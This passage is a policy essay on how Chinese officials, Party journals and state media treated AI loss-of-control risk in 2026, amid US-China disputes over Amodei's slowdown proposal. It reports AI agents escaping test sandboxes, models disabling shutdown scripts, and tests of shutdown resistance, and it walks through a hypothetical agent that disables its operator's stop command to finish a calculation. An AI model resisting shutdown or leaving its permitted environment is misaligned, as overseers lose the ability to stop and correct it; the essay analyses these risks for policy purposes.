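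Zhong takes the danger seriously. The commentary cites Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner and AI pioneer, who puts the chance of AI escaping control completely at 10 to 20 percent. It also cites Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who disagrees and thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concludes that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction.

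Zhong also argues that an AI agent's overall task can be unsafe even if every sentence it produces is safe, because it can combine thousands of small steps in a way its designers never imagined. Zhong doesn't mention China's own chatbot tests, but the same criticism applies to them because they mostly check single answers.

Zhong criticised Europe for regulating so strictly that it hampers innovation, and the United States for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety. Zhong cited the break-in as an example of what American laxity leads to, and called for guardrails on leading companies' models, clear limits on what agents may decide, and a system of laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response.

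The criticism of the United States is partly fair, since no federal law required OpenAI to prove that its test environment was secure. But OpenAI was testing the two models internally, one of them unreleased, and China's filing rules wouldn't have covered such a test either. A few weeks later, Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had left its sandbox, which made it harder to treat the problem as an American one.

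The break-in also gave Chinese companies a selling point. According to The Straits Times, Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate, after finding more tightly restricted American models less useful. Chinese developers already promoted open models partly as tools for cyber defence. Policymakers could therefore cite the incident as a reason to be less cautious about releasing models, even if it also made them more cautious about agents.

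### The quarrel before Amodei's essay

Relations were already poor when Amodei published his essay. On 30 August Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, set out terms for the AI talks that the two governments were planning. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the account wanted the United States to prove that its AI companies were subject to "the same safety, disclosure and audit rules" before any substantive discussion. The account also accused Anthropic of bad behaviour. Its posts are often a useful guide to official thinking, but it isn't a ministry and can't set China's negotiating terms.

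On 8 September three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). China's commerce ministry replied the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). Beijing rejected the accusations, called distillation a common industry practice and accused Washington of double standards, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU. de usar un "manual de Guerra Fría" contra su IA* (2026).

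Despite this quarrel, the Chinese press treated the Anthropic researchers' warnings as serious news. On 10 September, the website of *Guangming Daily*, a Party newspaper, carried a report from Global Times, a nationalistic state tabloid, with "doomsday warning" in its headline. Cowhig (2026) translated the report's opening in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. The reporters called the researchers' concerns "chilling" and explained that the researchers thought AI was advancing much faster than expected, though they were not predicting an immediate disaster.

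Like Zeng's interview with People's Daily, the tabloid's story shows that state media can report the risk of extinction. But one story doesn't prove what officials thought, and dangerous American technology is an obviously appealing subject for a Chinese tabloid.

### Chen Yixin and the threat to Party rule

Chen Yixin, the state security minister, outranks any of the commentators. On 13 September he wrote in a government outlet that advanced American models, including Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger the systems that run China's critical infrastructure. The article appeared within hours of Amodei's essay, so it was probably not a reply.

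The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026) reports that Chen's main concern was the stability of Communist Party rule. He warned that hostile forces could make fake video and audio for propaganda against China. A fabricated speech by Xi or another leader could spread instantly and cause unrest. He also expected AI to change warfare, giving an advantage to countries whose algorithms find targets and direct strikes faster. He proposed stronger Party control and government oversight of AI.

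In all of these examples, the AI does what its operator wants. The operator is an American hacker, a propagandist or a foreign army, and Chen is concerned because the target is China. Some of this misuse could be catastrophic, but it is a different problem from a system that nobody can stop. A ministry with Chen's priorities would invest in detecting deepfakes and protecting power grids, and would have less reason to ask whether a Chinese model might resist its own developer.

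*China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) is nevertheless evidence that officials respond to new capabilities before anyone has suffered much harm. Chan writes that Mythos's hacking skills soon made the Chinese aware of what such models meant for national security. An American security company then used AI to build an experimental tool that could quickly take over accounts on WeChat, a messaging service with 1.4 billion monthly users. The company didn't release the tool, but its existence worried people in China.

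Mythos made the danger concrete for a security minister because he could imagine a rival using it. Chan says senior officials are also paying more attention to escaping agents. He points to Xi's July speech and to a senior CAC official who cited the American break-outs when warning of "extreme loss of control".

### Who called the warnings "fearmongering"

A foreign ministry spokesperson made the charge of fearmongering when answering a question about Amodei's essay on 14 September. According to the Greek news site Enikos, which was relaying a Guardian report, the spokesperson said that fearmongering, confrontation and unfair competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The answer didn't include a claim that AI is safe.

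Global Times had already published a harsher editorial, calling the essay a "Cold War script", or "playbook" in some translations. It accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese AI first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. According to ABC Color, it objected to three of his proposals:

- The United States should not sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them.
- It should act against Chinese distillation of American models.
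- American companies should protect their models' weights, the trained parameters, from theft.

The editorial writers didn't dismiss the danger either. They used the scientists' fear as an argument for including China, saying that shutting it out would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development" (quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*).

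According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), the commerce ministry went further than the foreign ministry, describing Amodei's essay as "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. Stan points out that this treated a businessman's personal blog post as though it were White House policy. President Trump had rejected the calls to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

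Global Times also interviewed three Chinese experts for *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggested that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic against competition from cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said an AI company can raise its valuation by presenting its technology as decisive for civilisation. But Liu also said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

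Many Americans shared these suspicions. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. But a commercial motive doesn't make a warning false.

On the day the foreign ministry complained about fearmongering, TC260 released the third edition of its framework, which warns about loss of control. An official who thought the danger was imaginary would have struggled to approve that text. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government have more in common than people might assume. The ministry's complaint is better evidence of the government's view of Amodei than of its view of the risk.

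### Why a rival's warning looks like a trap

Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them. He therefore wanted a larger lead, and Global Times quotes his hope that chip limits and other measures would widen America's "significantly over the next 3-5 years".

Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind now and tighter controls leave them 18 months behind in three years. If China and the United States then agree to advance at the same reduced speed, China stays 18 months behind for as long as the agreement lasts. These numbers are invented, but a slowdown can preserve a lead in this way even if both sides keep their promises. China would also negotiate the agreement from a weaker position than it has today.

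Amodei's plan makes sense from an American point of view. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries kept developing AI. An American pause would achieve little if a less careful developer took the lead. But the plan gives China no reason to accept the first step. China is already short of chips, and it would have to trust the people who want to make the shortage worse.

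Later events increased the distrust. Amodei had urged Washington to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips in data centres abroad, and on 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. There is no evidence that his essay caused the rule, but because Chinese laboratories trained many of their best models by using foreign chips remotely, an official who had called the essay a containment plan could say he had been right.

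The best evidence for the distrust explanation comes from comparing September with the months before it. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) notes that in June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and many AI company employees raised the idea of slowing down. Some mainstream Chinese media covered them, but the government made no official statement and no major policy debate followed. Officials reacted harshly only after Amodei combined the idea with measures against China. Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that the Party will always respond to an attack on itself before it considers a policy proposal.

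Distrust can explain Beijing's anger in September, but it doesn't explain as well why Beijing said nothing in the summer, when people proposed a slowdown without attacking China. Chan offers a likely reason for the silence, which is that Chinese companies and officials think the point at which AI rapidly improves itself is still far off, partly because they have less computing power. They see no emergency that would justify stopping, and the companies want to move faster to catch up. Eric Xu of Huawei similarly suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up to feel the risks.

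Some versions of the distrust argument are impossible to disprove. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi Xijia, 2026), a Global Times report, quotes experts who thought that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. If a call to slow down and a refusal to slow down both count as containment, no American statement on the issue could count as sincere. The experts had some evidence, because politicians who opposed a slowdown did argue that America must stay ahead of China. But wanting to stay ahead of China has no bearing on whether a warning about AI is true.

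The distrust is mutual. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer for how large a lead the United States would need to slow down. She argues that Americans keep finding new reasons to think China is catching up, even though Chinese models have stayed months behind on benchmarks. If she is right, China could accept a larger gap and still not get the expected American slowdown.

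Some Chinese responses were less hostile than the official one. Sheehan and Zhuang found that much of the coverage in China's technology and business press was factual. Journalists followed American executives' positions and described the different camps. Sceptics questioned Amodei's motives or doubted that a slowdown could work. In private conversations, some influential people in Chinese AI policy were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in slowing down as one possible response.

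### What distrust does not explain

Distrust is a good reason for China to refuse a joint slowdown, but a much weaker reason not to test Chinese models at home. The table compares four measures China could take.

| Measure | Would China have to trust the United States? | What would China risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint slowdown | Yes, because a secret American project could pull ahead | Its chance of catching up |
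| Foreign evaluators in Chinese laboratories | Yes, because they would see sensitive work | Trade secrets and security information |
| Tests for shutdown resistance, with results sent to a Chinese regulator | No | Skilled staff, computing power and perhaps a short delay |
| Reports of dangerous incidents to a Chinese regulator | No | Some paperwork and embarrassment |

A Chinese company could run the shutdown tests on Chinese computers and give the results to the CAC. Anthropic would learn nothing from them, and Washington wouldn't have to do anything in return. The Chinese government would know more about its own companies' models and be in a better position to demand disclosure and audit rules for American companies, as Yuyuantantian did.

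A defender of the distrust explanation could reply that test results might leak. American officials could use them to argue for bans on Chinese models, just as China uses American incidents to criticise Washington. That risk matters to companies that want to sell abroad. But regulators can keep results confidential, and avoiding tests doesn't keep an open-weight model's weaknesses secret, because foreigners can test it themselves. The US government has already assessed GLM-5.2.

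Fear of falling behind is a better objection, since even a short delay matters more when a rival is trying to slow you down. It might justify a light test or a short deadline, but as with the postponed AI law, it is a much stronger argument against a pause than against testing.

Distrust is also a reason for China to test more. If Chen is worried about American attacks on power grids and other infrastructure, then even without believing Amodei he should want to know whether an attacker could hijack a Chinese agent or whether the agent might leave its test environment on its own.

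Existing Chinese standards leave room for outside checks. They let developers hire an assessor, and The Straits Times reports that they also envisage outside bodies and security researchers testing open models. China hasn't proposed placing independent monitors inside companies, which Anthropic advocates. It could require a Chinese company to use a Chinese assessor without going that far.

The gap in testing duties also predates the dispute over Amodei's essay. American chip limits already existed in 2025, when Beijing dropped long-term risks from its chatbot standard and CAICT published its ranking, so distrust may have contributed to both decisions. But CAICT's main stated reason was that the danger was distant. In September 2026, CNA summarised the prevailing Chinese view as a belief that AI is powerful but governable. That belief explains the lack of urgency better than distrust does.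 If AI is governable, though, a government should be willing to show how it would stop a dangerous model.

### From the Beijing summit to Shenzhen

The two governments kept talking throughout the quarrel. In May Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI. It built on unofficial contact that included 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019 between Tsinghua CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

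Xi visited Washington in late September, less than two weeks after the row over Amodei's essay. On 25 September the United States announced the new dialogue and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. The Americans called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reported. The Chinese name leaves out superintelligence, the most extreme form of AI, and is broad enough to cover a discussion of deepfakes or trade.

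An incident channel could be useful if, for example, an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computer systems. Without an explanation, Beijing might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. But the channel works only if the other side answers, and Thorbecke recalls in The Korea Times that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line in 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States. She also points out that such a channel works only after something has gone wrong. A government must also know about an incident before it can give a useful warning, and China has no general requirement that developers report incidents involving unreleased models.

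Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the APEC summit of Pacific economies. Three days earlier, the US government had issued its new rule on remote access to chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to it.

Xi said that China and the United States should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the official Chinese record, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This is the record's only sentence on AI safety. It doesn't mention a slowdown, a testing plan or any particular kind of model, and the record includes no remarks by Trump about AI.

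*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news site BigGo Finance, reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. Neither term appears in Xinhua's record. Such guardrails would be a real advance if they came with a list of dangerous abilities or a duty to test for them, but neither account mentions such a list or duty. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found that the summit had produced no major breakthrough.

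On the same day, Trump told APEC leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September, China had attacked an American businessman who called for a slowdown, but two months later its leader asked for cooperation on safety.

Xi's request suggests that Beijing objects less to discussing the danger than to discussing it on terms set by a rival. China is an equal in talks between two presidents, whereas Amodei's plan would have democracies coordinate first and bring China in later. But asking for coordination also makes China look responsible without obliging any Chinese company to do anything.

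### Safety in parallel

In July, before Amodei's essay and the worst of the argument about it, Sheehan (2026) proposed "AI safety in parallel" as a way around the distrust. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, he says he thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now, so each country should make its own AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. The two governments would still talk, to learn from each other's methods and see how seriously the other takes the problem.

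It would be most useful to share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or deliberately evading human control. Sheehan accepts that this is delicate, because a rival can sometimes learn from a test how to build the ability. He suggests sharing methods that improve safety far more than they improve performance. For example, he would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made its models 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. If technical details were too risky to share, officials could discuss their general approach to testing.

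Sheehan thinks the United States could also learn from China's system of filing and testing models, because he believes it didn't dramatically slow innovation. He doesn't want the United States to copy Chinese censorship.

His proposal doesn't require either side to believe the other's promises. An American official can't simply accept a Chinese claim to be testing for loss of control, but she can ask how the tests work, what counts as a failure and what happens next. From the answers, she can often tell whether anyone has thought about it. The answers won't prove that China will act on the results, but having them would be better than each government assuming that the other has abandoned safety to win the race.

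This avoids the main problem with Amodei's plan, because China wouldn't have to slow down or accept a larger American lead. Sheehan also wants to keep chips out of the talks. He would walk away if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in exchange for looser export controls, because he doubts a government would properly carry out measures it had agreed to as a concession.

Cooperation on AI will be difficult to separate from chip restrictions. Washington restricted remote access to chips three days before Xi asked for cooperation on AI, and Chinese officials cannot easily ignore a rule that affects how their companies train models. They could also argue, as people told Graylin in Shanghai, that laboratories with more chips would do more safety testing.

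The more serious limit is that the plan depends on each government wanting to act at home, because it can improve a test that a country already intends to run but can't persuade a country to run one. Sheehan says his approach may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops. If a careless laboratory in one country could cause a disaster in both, parallel efforts would protect both countries only as well as the weaker effort does.

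Both delegations would also be in an awkward position, because neither could point to a national law requiring developers to test whether their models evade control.

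## What Xi Jinping and the Party's journals say about loss of control

When Xi asked Trump in Shenzhen to help keep AI under human control, he used a phrase from the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms. In 2023 Xi put the phrase in his Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of the principles China wants in international rules. According to Sheehan, this made one ministry's advice a principle of the top leadership.

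Before then, Chinese leaders had usually asked for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks they mostly meant national security and China's own control over the technology. The Chinese word for "controllable", *kekong* (可控), is ambiguous in much the same way as *anquan*. In a June 2026 essay, the computer scientist Yang Jianlei uses it both for chips and software that no foreign government can cut off and for AI that is safe and reliable. "Controllable AI" in a Party text may therefore refer to supply chains. "Under human control" is harder to misread, so Xi's use of it was a real change in language.

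### From the Third Plenum to Xi's speech in Shanghai

The Third Plenum of July 2024 did not specify which dangers its system for supervising AI *anquan* should cover. The later *People's Daily* article called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models controllable. Sheehan suggested watching whether Beijing creates or strengthens an institution for frontier AI safety, and whether regulators make developers test their models for particular risks.

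The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI listed three measures that officials have cited ever since: technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Yang Jianlei recommended all three in June 2026, Xi did so in July, and Zhong Yan repeated them on the *Qiushi* website a week later. Because the wording has stayed the same for fifteen months, officials can safely build programmes around it. But it is so general that a ministry could set up all three systems to deal with deepfakes without ever asking whether a model resists shutdown.

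On 8 July 2026, Xi told a national gathering of scientists that AI's "double-edged sword" effect was becoming more obvious and that China should track new developments closely. Wen Ping's *Qiushi* commentary *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026), or "Let technology forever be humanity's tool", quotes the remarks. Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, giving the keynote there for the first time.

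Xi said in Shanghai that countries should develop AI openly and for shared benefit, take its risks seriously, respect one another's civilisations and improve global governance together. Yang Zekun (2026), a researcher at Renmin University in Beijing, quotes the part on risk in a commentary for *Beijing Daily*. Xi said AI should be a "trustworthy tool" for humanity. He asked for attention to dangers within the technology as well as those from its use. He wanted laws and regulations alongside the three systems from 2025, safeguards against misuse, and AI that always remains under human control.

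This broadly covers both catastrophes that the scientists fear. A leading AI safety researcher joked at the conference that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me", according to Graylin and colleagues.

However, in the same speech Xi also opposed countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above everyone else's. He named no country, but the complaint fits American technology controls. Yang Zekun treats it as part of the same point about risk, so a Chinese reader would take the passage to be partly about Washington.

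Yang Zekun also explains Xi's general words with familiar examples of biased algorithms, data leaks, deepfakes and misuse. He cites the 2023 chatbot rules as evidence that China is building the system Xi wants, and he warns that governance must not hold the technology back. He is one academic, but people close to China's regulators told Graylin much the same thing in Shanghai, saying that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Graylin concluded that Chinese regulators were unlikely to accept foreign proposals about loss of control but might be more receptive to proposals about criminals or terrorists misusing AI.

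Premier Li Qiang also mixed the general warning with familiar harms at the 2026 World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. According to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, he described an internet that was beginning to learn, decide, act and evolve by itself. He called for stronger defences as innovation speeds up, and for countries to prevent technology from going out of control. But the dangers he listed were cyberattacks, stolen data, false answers from models, poisoned training data and deepfakes. He also worried about ordinary workers trapped by algorithms designed only for efficiency. Regulators could find much to act on in the speech without testing any models for loss of control.

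### The argument that AI is only a tool

Some writers in the Party's journals think the scientists have misunderstood what AI is. Yang Jianlei makes this argument in *Red Flag Manuscript*, *Qiushi*'s sister magazine. He says a large model compresses a huge amount of data into patterns and uses them to predict what will happen in new situations. This imitates intelligent behaviour, but Yang holds that it gives the machine no consciousness, values or moral responsibility of its own.

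Yang then turns to Marx's theory of history, in which the tools people use to produce things show how far their society has developed. He counts AI among these tools, like the steam engine. He argues that because people made AI with their labour and knowledge, it extends their abilities and can free them from dull or dangerous work. In his view, anyone who fears that machines will replace humanity has mistaken a product for an independent being.

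Most of Yang's essay is about how China should develop AI. He wants the country to use its plentiful electricity, its factories and its data, to make its own chips, and to build smaller models for particular industries instead of worshipping large ones. He wants to dispel the fear of replacement before he turns to this strategy.

The Marxist philosopher Wang Weiguang goes further, concluding in the journal *Marxist Philosophy* that people who can create AI will surely be able to control it too (translated in Cowhig 2026, *Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy*). He accepts that AI can greatly surpass human thought and replace more and more of it, but thinks it will struggle to replace human thought completely, because people's thinking comes from living and working in a society.

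#### Why consciousness is the wrong test

As Yao and Zeng describe loss of control, the system must pursue a goal but need not feel anything. A chess program has no wish to win, but it still blocks its opponent's plans because doing so leads to positions it scores more highly.

Suppose a company trains an AI agent only to finish long calculations, and an operator tries to stop it halfway through one. The agent predicts a 5 percent chance of finishing if it lets the operator stop it, and a 90 percent chance if it disables the stop command. A program that picks the action with the higher chance will disable the command. To do this, it needs a goal, a prediction and access to the command, but not a fear of death. Likewise, researchers didn't have to settle whether OpenAI's o3 was conscious when they tested whether it resisted shutdown.

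Yang himself describes most of what this example requires. He writes that models predict unfamiliar situations and guide decisions with the results, and that industrial machines are changing from passive tools into active "agents" that perceive and decide. He could answer that people still choose the goals. People at the company in the example did choose the goal, but they made the mistake of choosing one that left out the operator's right to stop the work.

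Chinese developers aren't trying to build conscious machines either. Graylin found that their laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work". Proof that a machine could never be conscious would therefore change neither their plans nor the scientists' worry about those plans.

Wang Weiguang's conclusion has a different weakness, which is that making something doesn't guarantee control over it. People wrote the first computer worms and then lost control of them. Marx would have been a poor authority for the opposite view, because in *The Communist Manifesto* he and Engels compared capitalist society to a sorcerer who can no longer control the powers he has summoned.

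The tool view gets some things right. If AI is a tool, the company that built it and the person who used it remain responsible for any damage it causes. The view also discourages people from treating a chatbot as a friend or an oracle. These are good reasons to keep the word "tool" in law and education, but they don't show that AI will always stop when someone tells it to.

#### A tool today, or a tool if people keep it one

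Wen Ping's commentary shows how close the view of AI as a tool has come to the Party's main journal, *Qiushi*, and how that view's meaning can change there. One sentence is almost identical to one Yang published a month earlier. Both write that AI remains an extension of human labour and intellect, however clever its algorithms and however vast its computing clusters. They may have drawn on a common source, but *Qiushi*'s editors evidently found the idea acceptable.

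Yang uses the idea of AI as a tool to reassure people, while Wen Ping uses it to warn them. Wen Ping's commentary describes the danger that AI will decide who gets information, resources and opportunities while the public can neither understand nor challenge it, reducing people to data points for a machine to process. Wen Ping says outright that this is not a needless worry, and asks for laws, clear responsibility for companies and ethics reviews from research through to use. The commentary's title expresses the hope that technology will remain a tool, which would be pointless if it could never be anything else. Xi's remark that AI *should be* a trustworthy tool also expresses what he wants.

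Wen Ping's version of loss of control is close to one of Zeng Yi's fears, that people will lose control by handing over their decisions, and further from Yao's fear of a powerful system that deceives people.

Other writers in the Party's journals have drawn different conclusions from similar ideas. *Red Flag Manuscript* published Yang's essay as one of three by scholars with different approaches. In the second, Wang Xiaowei objects to treating AI as an ordinary technical upgrade, because people adopt it before they have examined its risks. He points out that Marx studied who controls machines and for what purpose, as well as how much they produce.

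Tang Shiqi (2026), who heads Peking University's School of International Studies, was more doubtful still in *Qunzhong*, a Party journal in Jiangsu province. He thinks AI already reasons more rigorously than the best human brain, and asks how people can use a tool that is cleverer than they are. He thinks people still have better intuition, moral feeling and taste, but leaves open whether they always will. He also expects AI to learn from how people treat each other, including their wars and deceptions, and thinks this will make its relationship with people dangerous. Writers can evidently say in the Party's journals that AI may be dangerous.

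#### Whether the tool view shapes policy

The dates suggest that essays like Yang's mostly accompany policy rather than shape it. By June 2026 the State Council had already launched AI Plus, officials had removed the chatbot standard's sentence on long-term risks, and CAICT had ranked loss of control as medium-low. Yang's safety advice repeated the Politburo's. Three months after his essay, TC260 described models that disable their shutdown scripts, which suggests that its drafters did not see AI's lack of consciousness as a reason to worry less.

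The essay's assumption that AI is a tool may matter more than the essay itself. CAICT tied loss of control to self-aware AGI, and the companies that signed November's agent convention blamed it on defects and attackers, as one would for a tool that has broken or been stolen. No official has cited this view as a reason for leaving out tests for loss of control, so we can only infer that it influenced the omission.

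### *Qiushi*'s November article and how much weight to give it

In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi* reportedly published a much stronger warning, that AI could threaten human survival in an intelligence explosion. Sheehan reportedly considers it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others read it as the journal's own view. It reportedly does not call for slowing down.

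The intelligence explosion would be the most important part, because it is the scientists' own explanation of how control might be lost. In Shanghai, Xi asked for human control without describing how people might lose it, and Wen Ping worried about people submitting to algorithms. TC260 had already written about AI's "self-accelerating trend" in September, but its framework is for people who work on standards, whereas *Qiushi* is for Party officials in every field, most of whom will never read a technical framework.

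Its editors would be unlikely to print such a warning if the Party line were that the catastrophe is impossible. The warning is still a weak sign that the leadership plans to restrain developers. A ban on the subject probably doesn't explain why it doesn't call for a slowdown, since Zeng had already argued for a slower pace in People's Daily. An author can believe in the danger and still want China to reach advanced AI first, or expect better safeguards to be enough.

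*Qiushi* and its sister publications print several kinds of text, and the name on the cover doesn't give them all the same authority.

| Kind of text | Example from 2026 | Whose view it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Speech under Xi's name | His speech on online content, in the issue of 1 December | Xi's, although he may have given the speech long before |
| Commentary under a pen name in the journal | Wen Ping on keeping technology a tool, 15 July | Probably that of the editors or a group writing for them |
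| Commentary under a pen name on the website | Zhong Yan on the Hugging Face break-in, 24 July | Much the same, but with less prominence |
| Essay signed by a scholar | Yang Jianlei in *Red Flag Manuscript*, June | The scholar's, within limits that the editors accept |

A repeated phrase, such as "emergency response", is evidence of what the leadership has settled on, but gives little indication of what the author thinks. A new phrase is better evidence of the author's or editors' views, and becomes evidence of the leadership's views if Xi or a Party decision adopts it. "Human control" was adopted in this way between 2021 and 2023. "Intelligence explosion" would also have to be adopted before anyone could call it the Party's position.

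The next issue of *Qiushi*, published on 1 December, contained a more authoritative text on a more familiar subject, Xi's speech from a Politburo study session on online content held a year earlier. According to the Hong Kong news site HK01, Xi said that a Party which can't master the internet can't stay in power for long. He wanted tighter regulation of new technologies, action against addiction, deepfakes and data leaks, and labels on AI-generated content. The Hong Kong financial news service etnet reports that he also listed ways to do this, including permits, financial penalties, changes to laws and joint enforcement by several agencies.

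Xi was much more specific in his speech on online content than he was in Shanghai, though a speech on that subject couldn't fairly be expected to discuss superintelligence. He connected online content directly to the Party's survival and told officials which powers to use. On loss of control, he has asked for systems but left others to decide what those systems should look for.

On 23 November *The New York Times* published an opinion article predicting that China would panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies. *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*, published in the state-run Global Times, dismissed the prediction as fiction and described the Chinese debate as clear-eyed. The tabloid was defending China against a foreign newspaper, so the article is a poor guide to private discussions in Beijing, but the tabloid's writers saw no need to prepare readers for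 a clampdown.

### Fu Xiaoqiang's case for faster laws

About ten days after the reported *Qiushi* warning, another senior figure, Fu Xiaoqiang, called for quicker action on AI. Fu runs the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with links to the intelligence services. His article appeared on 26 November on the front page of *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains officials. Hoje Macau's *Responsável defende uso de IA para conter riscos* (2026) reports that he contrasted rapid progress in AI, quantum computing and gene editing with the slow pace of laws, ethical norms and supervision.

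Fu wanted faster legislation on AI, data security and biotechnology, and told Party and state leaders to prepare for the worst. Zhou Hui could have used almost the same argument for his power to suspend dangerous AI. But the dangers Fu described were deepfakes, manipulation of people's thinking and biased algorithms, which could weaken trust in society, change the public's emotional state and interfere with the state's decisions. He also warned that a cyberattack or a false news story could set off a series of much larger failures in finance or supply chains. He accused unnamed countries of using their technological superiority to contain rivals.

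These concerns resemble those of Chen Yixin, the state security minister, who listed six main risks from AI in September (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Both men could consider AI dangerous and still give loss of control a low priority, because their job is to look for enemies, and enemies can use AI as a new weapon.

Fu's main remedy was a national AI network that would combine data from government bodies and industries and watch for technological, financial and biological threats in real time. It could notice an outbreak of malware or an unusual purchase of dangerous materials sooner than separate agencies would. But the state would then depend on AI for some of its most important warnings, and a mistaken or manipulated system could hide a threat or report a false one. Zeng's objection to letting AI make people's decisions applies here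 too, so the network would need people who can check its conclusions without relying on it.

The laws Fu wants could therefore pass quickly and still do little about loss of control. A law on deepfakes and foreign interference would address most of his concerns. To address Yao's, the drafters would also have to require testing of the models.

### What had followed by December 2026

Xi's list in Shanghai gives a fair standard for judging what the state has done, because it is his own.

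| What Xi asked for | What China has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | Binding rules for public chatbots, companion apps and agents installed on phones; a promised national law | A general duty to test powerful models before companies use them internally |
| Technical monitoring | Tests by CAICT and state-backed laboratories; independent monitoring by Concordia AI | A duty to submit models to tests for loss of control |
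| Risk warning | Security alerts, TC260's framework and a channel for incidents with the United States | A general duty to report incidents involving unreleased models |
| Emergency response | AI *anquan* in the national emergency plan | A known legal power to suspend the development of a dangerous model |
| Human control | A policy on agents and a mandatory standard in preparation | A required test of whether people can stop an agent that resists |

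Sheehan's two signs from 2024, new institutions and compulsory tests for frontier risks, give a similar picture. China has created institutions, including CnAISDA and TC260's working group on AI safety, but neither is known to have the power to hold back a model. The largest new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, is international. Twenty-nine countries founded it on 16 July 2026, with its headquarters in Shanghai and no major Western democracy among its members. Graylin describes it as an effort to build infrastructure and skills in developing countries, so it isn't a substitute for a testing agency. The compulsory tests had not appeared.

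The leadership's best-known spending promises also concern the spread of AI. In Shanghai, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, along with cooperation centres for Southeast Asia and Africa. The state pays for some safety research through its laboratories, but it is not known to have announced a budget for a national evaluator. An evaluator would need its own funding, because testing frontier models takes expensive computing power and people whom companies also want to hire.

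Companies have made some changes that the rules don't clearly require. Concordia AI reported in September that Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. In October it reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems before anyone can download the model. But a company under commercial pressure can drop a voluntary precaution.

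The state has meanwhile found a reason to restrict some AI technology. Graylin and colleagues cite July reports by Reuters and the *Financial Times* that officials were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. By late October, Concordia AI was explaining new AI export controls to its readers and telling them not to expect open-weight releases to end. If the controls single out the most capable models, officials will need a way to identify them, and they could use the same method to decide which models to test for loss of control.
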